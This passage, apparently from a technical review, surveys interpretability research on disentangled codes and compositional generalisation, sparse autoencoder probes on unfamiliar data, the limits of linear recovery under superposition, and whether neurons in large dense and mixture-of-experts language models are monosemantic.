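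Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found that encouraging one unit per factor did not help with new combinations. They trained autoencoders on a random 10% of the combinations in a dataset, froze them, and trained a linear model on only a few hundred labelled images to predict each factor from the frozen network. They then tested on the remaining combinations. Increasing $\beta$, which strengthens the pressure towards independence, made the results worse, and removing that pressure ($\beta = 0$) was usually best. On dSprites, higher disentanglement scores went with equal or worse generalisation.

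These results don't necessarily conflict. Mahon and colleagues compared different methods, while Xu and colleagues mainly varied $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ can also make the encoder discard information, and that loss may have caused the decline, rather than the separation of factors. Xu and colleagues also withheld combinations at random, which leaves many similar ones in training.

The researchers found stronger generalisation with a different kind of code, an emergent language. The encoder describes each image as a sequence of up to about ten discrete symbols with no preset meanings, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from this message. The linear model did best with the activations after the decoder had begun to process the message, rather than with the message itself. This representation's advantage over the VAEs was greatest when labelled or unlabelled images were scarce.

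MPI3D has seven factors with 100 possible values in total, so a seven-symbol message with a vocabulary of 100 could describe any image using one symbol per factor. The networks did not learn this simple language, and they generalised better when they were allowed longer messages or more symbols. A code can therefore support new combinations even if it is hard for a person to read.

### How later layers undo a factorised code

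*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies how a decoder can fail even when it receives a perfect code. The network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and has to draw a blurred dot at that position. Its training data include every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no dots in a large central region of the image.

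The team supplied the coordinates in several ways, one of which gave every possible value of $x$ and of $y$ its own input unit. Each unit therefore had a single meaning, and only two were active at a time. Networks failed in the central region with this code, as they did with the others. Interference between overlapping features can't explain the failure with this code, because its input features didn't overlap.

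The networks whose outputs the team examined typically drew several dots. Suppose the requested position is (14, 14), and training included (14, 3) and (3, 14). The network draws something like the sum of the training images that share either coordinate. Liang and colleagues call this superposition, but they mean a sum of memorised images, not overlapping feature directions. They describe how similar two positions are to the network with

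$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x\kappa_y$$

where $\kappa_x$ is 1 if the positions have the same $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_y$ does the same for $y$. $K$ is 1 if either coordinate matches. To draw a single dot, the network needs the place where both match.

The team also measured how well each layer keeps the coordinates apart:

$$F = 1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

Here $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are the squared sizes of the changes in a layer's activations when $x$ or $y$ moves slightly, and $g_{xy}$ is the dot product of those two changes. $F$ is 1 when the changes are perpendicular, and it fell gradually from layer to layer. The task does not require this drop, because moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards change the image in perpendicular ways, so a correct output would have an $F$ close to 1.

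### Two ways to restore recombination

Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One changes the architecture so that each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ has its own image-sized grid of weights. With this change alone, the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on new ones. The team then added penalties that push each grid towards a simple pattern. Each grid came to resemble a stripe, vertical for a value of $x$ and horizontal for a value of $y$, and the network could draw dots in regions missing from training.

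The other remedy was to add images of single vertical and horizontal stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew crossed stripes at new positions. When the team added some dots from outside the withheld region, the network learned to draw proper dots inside the region too.

Including stripes also greatly reduced the amount of data the network needed. The number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy on position grew roughly as $N^3$ with dots alone, where $N$ is the width of the image, but only in proportion to $N$ when stripes were included. Doubling the width therefore requires about eight times as many images with dots alone, but only twice as many with stripes.

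But the stripes may help simply because they pass through the withheld region. When the network trains on dots alone, no image lights up the pixels deep inside that region, so some of the original failure could come from never having to draw anything there. That would not explain the missing squares in dSprites, because other shapes appeared in the same places.

In both remedies, the later layers learn what each factor contributes to the output. A disentangled input has one unit for each factor, but it doesn't require the later layers to learn those contributions.

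### Building recombination into the architecture

Another approach is to design a layer that can replace one factor without disturbing the others. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, represent an object as a set of roles, such as colour and shape, and fillers, such as red and square. Each role has a vector $r_j$ and each filler a vector $f_j$. Their outer product $r_j \otimes f_j$ is a grid of numbers that binds the two together, and the object is the sum of these grids:

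$$O = \sum_j r_j \otimes f_j$$

The role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying $O$ by a role vector returns that role's filler and nothing else. To give object 1 the colour of object 2, the network can compute

$$O_3 = O_1 - r_{\text{colour}} \otimes f^{(1)}_{\text{colour}} + r_{\text{colour}} \otimes f^{(2)}_{\text{colour}}$$

The same operation works whether or not the resulting combination is familiar. The model's attention layer learns which roles to look up and where to put the results.

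The researchers tested the new attention on a version of the task in which a network combines two inputs. They withheld red squares, squares on the right, or large objects on the right from training. Averaged over five random seeds, one layer of the new attention had a lower loss on the withheld combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or a one-layer residual network. It kept this advantage when the researchers added a component that mixed two factors, such as shape and colour.

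This result is promising, but the conditions were very favourable. The network received the true factors, already arranged into roles and fillers, so it never had to identify a shape in an image. The layer's design also closely matches the task. The mixed component is easier to handle than interactive factors in images, because the network apparently still received the separate factors as well. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz also caution that the advantage may not persist when several layers are stacked.

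The method does not need one unit per factor. In the experiment, each role had its own coordinate, but rotating all the role vectors together would leave every lookup unchanged, as long as the network used the rotated vectors. The role vectors do have to be perpendicular.

### How far the results apply to language models

The image experiments show that giving each factor its own unit does not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. They are much weaker evidence of how often a language model would fail. The datasets have five to seven factors, most with only a few values, and the tests remove whole blocks of combinations that would otherwise be as common as any other. Text has far more features, and each appears in a great variety of contexts.

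That variety may matter more than the form of the code. Montero and colleagues cite a study by Chaabouni and others (2020) of languages that networks invented to communicate, in which both entangled and disentangled codes handled new combinations if the training set was rich enough. Montero and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bowers and others (2016) that favours single-feature units. A network that had to recall lists of words succeeded with new words only when it had learned highly selective units for letters.

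Interactive factors probably exist in language too. A model might process the language and topic of a French email about a refund almost separately, but it can't do that with "not" and "good", because the meaning of "not good" depends on how the two words combine. Even with a clean unit for each word, later layers would still have to compute the combined meaning. Liang and colleagues suggest that attention may already encourage language models to keep factors separate, but they consider it an open question whether this helps with new combinations.

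## How sparse features behave on unfamiliar inputs

In the image experiments, researchers could give a network the true factors, but nobody can do this for a language model. The nearest substitute is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which extracts an approximate list of features from a trained model. Researchers have built classifiers on these features and tested them on unfamiliar text and images. Others have asked whether a model's own activations become sparser when its input is unfamiliar. This is a separate question, because it concerns the network itself rather than a classifier added to it.

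### Classifiers built on sparse features

If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. The competing methods, which included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the model's activations directly.

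The team chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner would, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help with scarce data or unequal classes either.

Kantamneni and colleagues also flipped up to half of the training labels. They found no average advantage for a sparse probe with 128 latents, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that sparse features helped image classifiers. But Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gains with very noisy labels. Kantamneni and colleagues could not test labels that noisy, because yes-or-no labels contain no information once half of them are wrong.

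For eight tasks, the team also trained probes on ordinary examples and tested them on altered ones. Some were in another language, some had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and some were deliberately difficult. The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary linear probe.

The researchers first suspected that some latents were only accidentally connected to the task. They had o1, an OpenAI model, rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than altering the text had lowered it. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

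A better explanation came from the task of detecting the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. This latent could be perfectly monosemantic, with the English phrase as its one feature. It failed because the task needed a broader feature that covered the phrase in both languages.

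A latent can also represent an accidental property of the data. In a task that distinguished human writing from AI writing, one latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The ordinary probe had picked up the same difference.

SAE latents did have an advantage in one case. A majority vote of three language models marked a quarter of the labels in a grammar dataset as wrong. On those sentences, a single latent was more accurate than the probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

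In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. The team used one dataset and took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2%. Their share fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the ordinary probe a better way to combine tokens.

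### Answerable questions and altered photographs

An abstract concept may be a harder test, because it can take different forms in different settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. They searched an SAE with 131,000 latents using 2,000 questions about short passages. On similar questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. This comparison favours the probe, which has a trainable weight for every activation, while a single-latent classifier has only a trainable scale and threshold.

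Neither the latents nor the linear probe did consistently better on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations in which a variable might be missing. A few latents did fairly well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, while the linear probe did badly, but the leading latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question but did not beat the best single latent on the others.

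The SAE contained good latents for several of the other datasets, but the search on the original questions had not selected them. Heindrich and colleagues see this mainly as a failure of the search method. It could also mean that the SAE has several narrow features that work on different datasets, but no general feature for answerability.

Sparse features have done somewhat better with images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either the final activations of three pretrained image models or SAE latents computed from those activations. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and on four shifted datasets with the same classes.

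| Model and features | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, original | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet, original | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
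| ResNet, SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

SAE features did better than the original activations in only five of 12 comparisons on shifted data, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they do better on out-of-distribution images. With DINOv2, the SAE features did better in three of four comparisons but scored almost nine points lower on artistic renditions. They did worse in every comparison with ResNet.

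The gains that did occur probably don't come just from the greater width of the SAE's code, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original activations. However, the researchers lacked the resources to tune the classifiers extensively, and they acknowledge that tuning might raise the original activations' scores.

### How a new combination can defeat a linear probe

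Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that failures like these are not evidence against sparse features in superposition. They distinguish representing features linearly from recovering them linearly. A network represents features linearly if its activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Even then, a linear probe may not be able to recover those values.

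A small example shows why. Suppose a network stores three features in two activations:

$$(y_1, y_2) = z_1\,(1, 0) + z_2\,(0, 1) + z_3\,(-1, -1)$$

Exactly two features are active on each input, with values between 0 and 1, and the probe classifies whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. The training data include inputs with features 1 and 2 active and inputs with features 2 and 3 active, but none with features 1 and 3 active together.

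On the training data, the probe can be right every time by checking whether $y_1$ is above 0.5. When features 1 and 2 are active, $y_1$ equals $z_1$. When features 2 and 3 are active, $y_1$ is never positive, and the correct answer is always no. But on the withheld pair, $y_1 = z_1 - z_3$. If $z_1$ is 0.9 and $z_3$ is 0.6, then $y_1$ is 0.3 and the probe wrongly answers no. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, its accuracy on the withheld pair is 62.5%.

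The activations still contain the right answer. The three pairs of features occupy separate regions of the plane, so the activations identify the active pair. For the withheld pair, $z_1 = y_1 - y_2$. The boundary between the two answers is straight in feature space but bent in activation space. A linear probe can't represent the bend, and the training data contain no evidence of it.

If each feature had its own dimension, the geometric obstacle would disappear, and a probe that used only $z_1$ would be right on every pair. Training might still produce a probe that relies on feature 2, because feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in the training data.

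### How many dimensions recovery takes

A larger network has more room, but perhaps not enough for linear recovery. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate. Suppose at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once. If their directions are suitably random, a non-linear method can recover them from a number of dimensions of order

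$$k \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that linear recovery needs almost the square of $k$. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues state the bound, the number of dimensions must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

For a million features with 100 active, the formulas give widths of about 920 and 20,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a typical language model's width of 4,096 lies between the two.

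These numbers are only rough guides to scale, because both formulas omit a constant factor, which the calculation sets to 1. In the team's simulations, the constant for non-linear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The constant for linear recovery depends on how much error is acceptable.

The difference also depends heavily on how many features are active. With ten active instead of 100, the same formulas give about 115 and 500, both well below 4,096. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model. The SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used on shifted data had about 114 active latents per token.

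Garg and colleagues also showed that giving a linear probe a bias and a non-linear activation function barely increases the number of features a model can store. Each latent of a standard SAE encoder is a probe of this kind, as is each neuron in the network's next layer. If a feature can be recovered only by a more elaborate method, the network may have difficulty using it, unless it spreads the computation over several layers.

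The limit applies to recovering all the features, but a probe trained for one label can do well with fewer dimensions. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 features, the linearly recovered features had a correlation below 0.1 with the true values, yet one of them could still identify the label with an AUC of about 0.93.

### The dictionary as the bottleneck

An SAE can fail because its encoder picks the wrong latents or because its dictionary, the list of feature directions in its decoder, is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes using artificial data whose true feature directions they knew. They compressed up to 10,000 features into fewer activations, with ten features active at a time in the main tests. As in the example, the label was whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the feature list during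 training, and only with features from the second half during the test.

The team compared the SAE encoder, whose weights are learned from the training data, with FISTA, an older algorithm that computes the latents afresh for each input. FISTA usually starts with every latent at zero, measures the error between the reconstruction and the actual activations, adjusts the latents to reduce it, and sets very small values to zero. It repeats these steps 100 times or more. FISTA needs a dictionary but learns nothing from the training combinations, so it should not favour them.

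With the true dictionary, FISTA led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size tested. The average correlation between its latents and the true features was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones. Superposition therefore did not prevent FISTA from recovering new combinations in these simulations.

FISTA with an SAE's dictionary did little better than the SAE's own encoder, with correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4 for both. A classical method that alternates between running FISTA and improving the dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. With 100 features, this method needed only about 1,000 training examples to reach 0.98, while the SAEs stayed below 0.5 regardless of the amount of training data.

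The SAEs learned directions that were far from the true ones. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.35. An SAE with a ReLU encoder activated around 120 latents per input, of which about one was correct. A TopK SAE activated ten latents, which was the right number, but almost all were wrong.

The classical method also failed on large problems. With 5,000 features, its directions were about as bad as the SAEs', and with 10,000, its correlation with the true features fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore consider learning the dictionary at scale to be the main unsolved problem.

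The evidence against the dictionary is less clear for small problems. With 100 features, a TopK SAE learned fairly accurate directions (cosine similarity 0.93). When the researchers started the classical method from its dictionary, the correlation on new combinations was already 0.87. Yet the latents from TopK encoders reached only 0.35 to 0.45 in another experiment with 100 features, which suggests that the encoder also contributed to the problem. In an appendix, the researchers still describe the encoder as the bottleneck in one experiment.

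The classical method gave slightly better classifiers on real language models. With activations from Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8% across eight text datasets, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. But these tests used ordinary held-out text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so their explanation remains untested on text that combines concepts in unfamiliar ways.

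### What follows from a failed probe

When an SAE probe fails on new data, the SAE may have the wrong directions, or it may have a clean feature that is narrower than the task requires. The French version of "living room" is an example of the second problem, and superposition isn't needed to explain it. A linear probe on the original activations can also fail because the boundary between classes is curved. None of these failures shows that the network has lost the information.

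A failed probe is even weaker evidence about whether a network with single-feature units would generalise worse, because the probe is not part of the network. The results do contradict the practical hope that classifiers built on current SAE features would be more robust than those built on ordinary activations.

### Concentrated activations on difficult inputs

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of language models without using an SAE. They took the list of activations $h$ at the last layer and last token of a prompt, and calculated how much of its energy, or sum of squares, belongs to the largest 10% of the entries:

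$$S(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of entries with the largest absolute values. If one of ten entries is 3 and the other nine are 1, the largest has half of the energy. None of the entries is zero, so this measures concentration, not how many units are active.

Activations became more concentrated as tasks got harder. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and the concentration of Qwen2.5-7B's activations was above 0.89. Concentration also increased when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned, when the text was longer, and when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions. The added options also make the prompt longer, so that test may partly measure the effect of length.

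The pattern holds on average but is noisy for individual problems. In a sample of 10,000 problems from another maths dataset, the $p$-values were below $10^{-117}$, but a correlation of only about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value in a sample that large. The effect was also weaker and less consistent in the middle layers.

A difficult problem can still resemble the training data. To study familiarity directly, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts generated by logical rules, then tested the models on memorised facts, familiar combinations of rules and unfamiliar combinations. The table shows results for two of the models, in per cent.

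| Parameters and measure | Memorised facts | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million, accuracy | 71 | 50 | 24 |
| 40 million, energy in largest 10% | 41.98 | 41.98 | 42.15 |
| 1.34 billion, accuracy | 81 | 63 | 38 |
| 1.34 billion, energy in largest 10% | 45.67 | 45.86 | 46.22 |

The larger model's activations were about half a point more concentrated for unfamiliar combinations than for memorised facts. The smaller model's accuracy fell even further, but the concentration of its activations barely changed. A model can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs without its activations becoming noticeably more concentrated.

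Concentration did not always accompany poor performance during training either. The share of energy in the largest 5% of entries rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. The share then fell back to about 27.8% as accuracy levelled off at around 75%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model first picks out a few useful features and later spreads its representation of familiar inputs over more of them. On this account, representations of unfamiliar inputs stay concentrated because the model has not learned those inputs as well, and the concentration would not itself cause the errors.

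The team also used concentration to choose worked examples of similar difficulty to each new problem. This gave 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative, a difference of seven problems. Concentration may be a useful rough sign of difficulty, but this result doesn't show that concentration causes errors.

### More active features when words are misspelt

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, then trained SAEs on its activations. They added typos to new stories and counted how many different latents became active at least once in each text. The number rose steadily with the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher in the sixth of the model's eight layers.

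The researchers found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 5% of the words also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The researchers interpret the additional latents as spurious concepts that may distract the model.

Other explanations are possible. Misspelt text is more varied, so it could activate more latents over a whole passage even if no single token activated more than usual. The small model's SAEs were also trained only on clean text, and their encoders may work badly on typos. Simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that an encoder can select latents very poorly, especially when there are many features. The encoder explanation is less convincing for Llama, because its SAE was trained on real chatbot conversations, which presumably contained typos.

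These results don't contradict those of Jin and colleagues, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has four activations and an SAE has these four directions:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have evenly spread energy but need only one latent, while (2, 0, 0, 0) have all their energy in one entry but need all four latents. The second list is therefore sparser than the first by Jin and colleagues' measure and less sparse by Suresh and colleagues'. Jin and colleagues also used one token at the last layer, while Suresh and colleagues counted latents over a whole text at earlier layers.

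Suresh and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect when they tried to correct the unusual activations. They fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE latents on passages with speech-recognition errors moved towards their average on clean passages. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the faulty passages exactly right, up from 49.5%, but its score on clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Clean passages have no transcription errors to correct, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than removing latents that those errors had activated.

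## Whether single-feature units persist in large general-purpose models

The networks that researchers have built to have single-feature units are mostly small, and it is less clear what happens to such units in ordinary language models with billions of parameters. The claim that individual neurons stay monosemantic as models grow is easy to confuse with the claim that large models have single-feature directions, whether or not these line up with neurons. The second claim can be true without the first, since Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had a fairly clean direction for Arabic script but no neuron that matched it.

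### Neurons in the Pythia models

The main early evidence on neurons comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who used sparse probes to study seven models from the Pythia family. The models have similar designs, which makes it easier to compare sizes. They represented features differently in different layers.

In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons seem to share features heavily. These layers have to join tokens into meaningful units, since a model receives "social security" as two tokens and sometimes splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard". One early neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone looking only at those 20 examples would have missed almost everything else it responds to.

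Superposition suits word pairs well. Only one pair of consecutive tokens can end at a given position, so two of these features never have the interference that comes from being active at the same time. The weights also fit this account, since the product of bias and incoming weights, which Yan and colleagues later used to compare models, suggested that superposition was greatest in the early layers. That evidence is indirect because it relies on an idealised model of how superposition works.

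In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found what they call context neurons, which indicate what kind of text the model is reading. One fires on the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. The researchers suggest that such features are important enough to be given a whole neuron, and that they are harder to store in superposition because several can be present at once. But even these neurons matched their contexts imperfectly, since many code neurons did not fire inside comments and the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages.

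On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a feature in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a single neuron as models grew, while detection of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some very simple properties of the text, single-neuron probes worked best in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn rarer features, which then get their own neurons, and they may also split a broad feature among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalised for emphasis online. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model, even though its neurons are more specific. A falling probe score therefore doesn't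 necessarily mean that neurons are becoming more polysemantic.

### Removing a French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues also fixed the activation of a French neuron at zero and measured the loss on French text. The loss rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and also found less damage in larger models. They based their hypothesis that having fewer monosemantic neurons improves performance partly on this result.

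But the test measures how much a model depends on one neuron, not how many features that neuron responds to. The damage was concentrated on French text, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the neurons as typically monosemantic. A neuron can respond only to French and still matter little because other neurons carry the same information.

The results therefore have at least two explanations. A larger model may have fewer neurons devoted to French and rely more on polysemantic ones. Or it may have more French neurons, either because several do the same job or because one has split into neurons for different kinds of French text. Removing groups of neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If the larger model has many redundant French neurons, removing all of them should make its performance much worse on French but only slightly worse on other languages.

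The effect could be this much smaller in the larger model without a decline in monosemanticity. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, roughly 43 times as many as the smaller model's 12,000, and the damage was 40 times smaller. That is about what one would expect if each neuron contributed a proportionally smaller share of the model's output. But the comparison uses only one neuron from each model, so the close match could be a coincidence.

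Wang and colleagues also cite Gurnee and colleagues as evidence that monosemantic neurons are "sparser" in larger models. But Gurnee and colleagues found that representations became sparser, meaning that fewer neurons were needed to detect a feature. If anything, this suggests that larger models have more single-feature neurons.

An average over all neurons may also hide differences between them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines Rosetta neurons, which have close counterparts in other models. It predicts that these neurons become more selective relative to the rest as models grow, which could be true even if the typical neuron became less selective. For language models, it measures selectivity by whether a neuron strongly affects a few words in the vocabulary and has little effect on the others.

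### Neurons in newer language models

A Pythia neuron calculates one weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. Neurons in many newer models, including Llama and OLMo, calculate two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and combine them:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 2, the activation $a$ is about 3.5. If both are −2, it is about 0.5, which is also positive. The signs of $g$ and $u$ can combine in four ways, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows that a neuron can behave differently in each.

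One of their examples is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output makes the word "again" more likely. When $g$ and $u$ are both positive, the strongest activations have no obvious theme. When $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". A clear connection to "again" appears only when both are negative, for instance after "once". These activations are rare and small, so a researcher who looked only at the largest activations would have missed them. This is one hand-picked neuron, but it shows that monosemanticity has become harder to judge in newer models.

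There is also good evidence that individual neurons in these models can be useful units for explaining behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measured how much higher the model scored "are" than "is" after "The parents". They estimated each neuron's effect on this difference, kept the neurons with the largest effects and fixed the others at their average activations.

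About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Holding those neurons fixed instead removed nearly all of it. The researchers needed about as many SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of the whole MLP, whose coordinates mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

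The team also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found 257 neurons whose effect on the answer was above a cutoff, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron from the capital-naming group was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

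A circuit can be small without its neurons being monosemantic, because it covers only what they do in one task. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston. Another helps to produce "Austin" but is described as responding to "words ending in 'un'". Either neuron might do something else on other text. The descriptions were also only partly reliable as a guide to what the neurons do, since changing the group labelled "state" did not change the model's top answer.

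Other measurements may exaggerate how polysemantic neurons are. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in sentences about rivers and about money. A standard score counts these as two concepts, but the neuron may just detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that about 57% of the input pairs behind high scores shared a word form. The test data consisted of words with several meanings, so the share is probably lower in ordinary text. The underlying pattern appeared in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, but individual neurons were classified only in models with up to 13 billion.

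### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models now use mixtures of experts, and the routing could make neurons more monosemantic even if no one intends it to. For example, a neuron that would respond to both closing brackets and Korean text responds only to brackets in practice if the router never sends Korean text to its expert.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example of routing that separates a word's meanings. In a model with 8,192 experts, 86% of the experts that processed the token "bank" were different when the context was about rivers rather than finance. The experts that the two contexts shared mostly handled grammatical words. A neuron in an expert used in only one of the contexts may therefore never have to distinguish the two meanings.

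Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in 12 existing models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX, code and kinds of ordinary text. For each concept, they reported the best result from any layer of a dense model, or from any expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. They mainly compared models with similar numbers of active parameters, those used for each token.

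Experts scored higher than dense layers, especially with one-neuron probes, which often came close to the highest possible score. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters, outscored the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many. Models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time also scored higher. A Qwen model that uses about 6% outscored Mixtral, which uses a quarter. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

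However, the comparison favours experts. A mixture has many more experts than a dense model has layers, so choosing the best expert gives the mixture more chances of a high score. The probes also used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert. This reflects how the expert works in practice, but the router has already done some of the classification.

The filter can also affect the score. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing positive and negative examples before they removed the tokens routed to other experts, but not afterwards. If 95% of the remaining tokens are positive, a probe that always answers yes has an F1 of about 0.97, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Selecting the highest-scoring expert would tend to favour such cases. A neuron that detects one feature well may also respond to others, so the results are better evidence that experts contain useful detectors than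 that their neurons are monosemantic.

The chess models of Yang and colleagues allow a more controlled comparison. Among these, the ordinary mixture-of-experts model scored better than the dense model, as Herbst and colleagues would expect, but its scores were still far from those of a model with one dedicated neuron for each fact about the board.

Researchers also disagree about whether an expert has a single function. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts, and found specific functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. For most experts, another language model could use the label to recognise passages where the expert was active, with an F1 above 0.8. Each label was based on the 20 passages where the expert had the most effect, so it could miss what the expert does elsewhere.

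*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that individual experts respond to unrelated concepts, and that the meaningful unit is the path a token takes through the experts in successive layers. The same word took visibly different paths when it had different functions in a sentence. If this is right, routing gives a model single-feature paths even though its individual experts are not single-feature units. Neither finding shows what the neurons inside the experts respond to.

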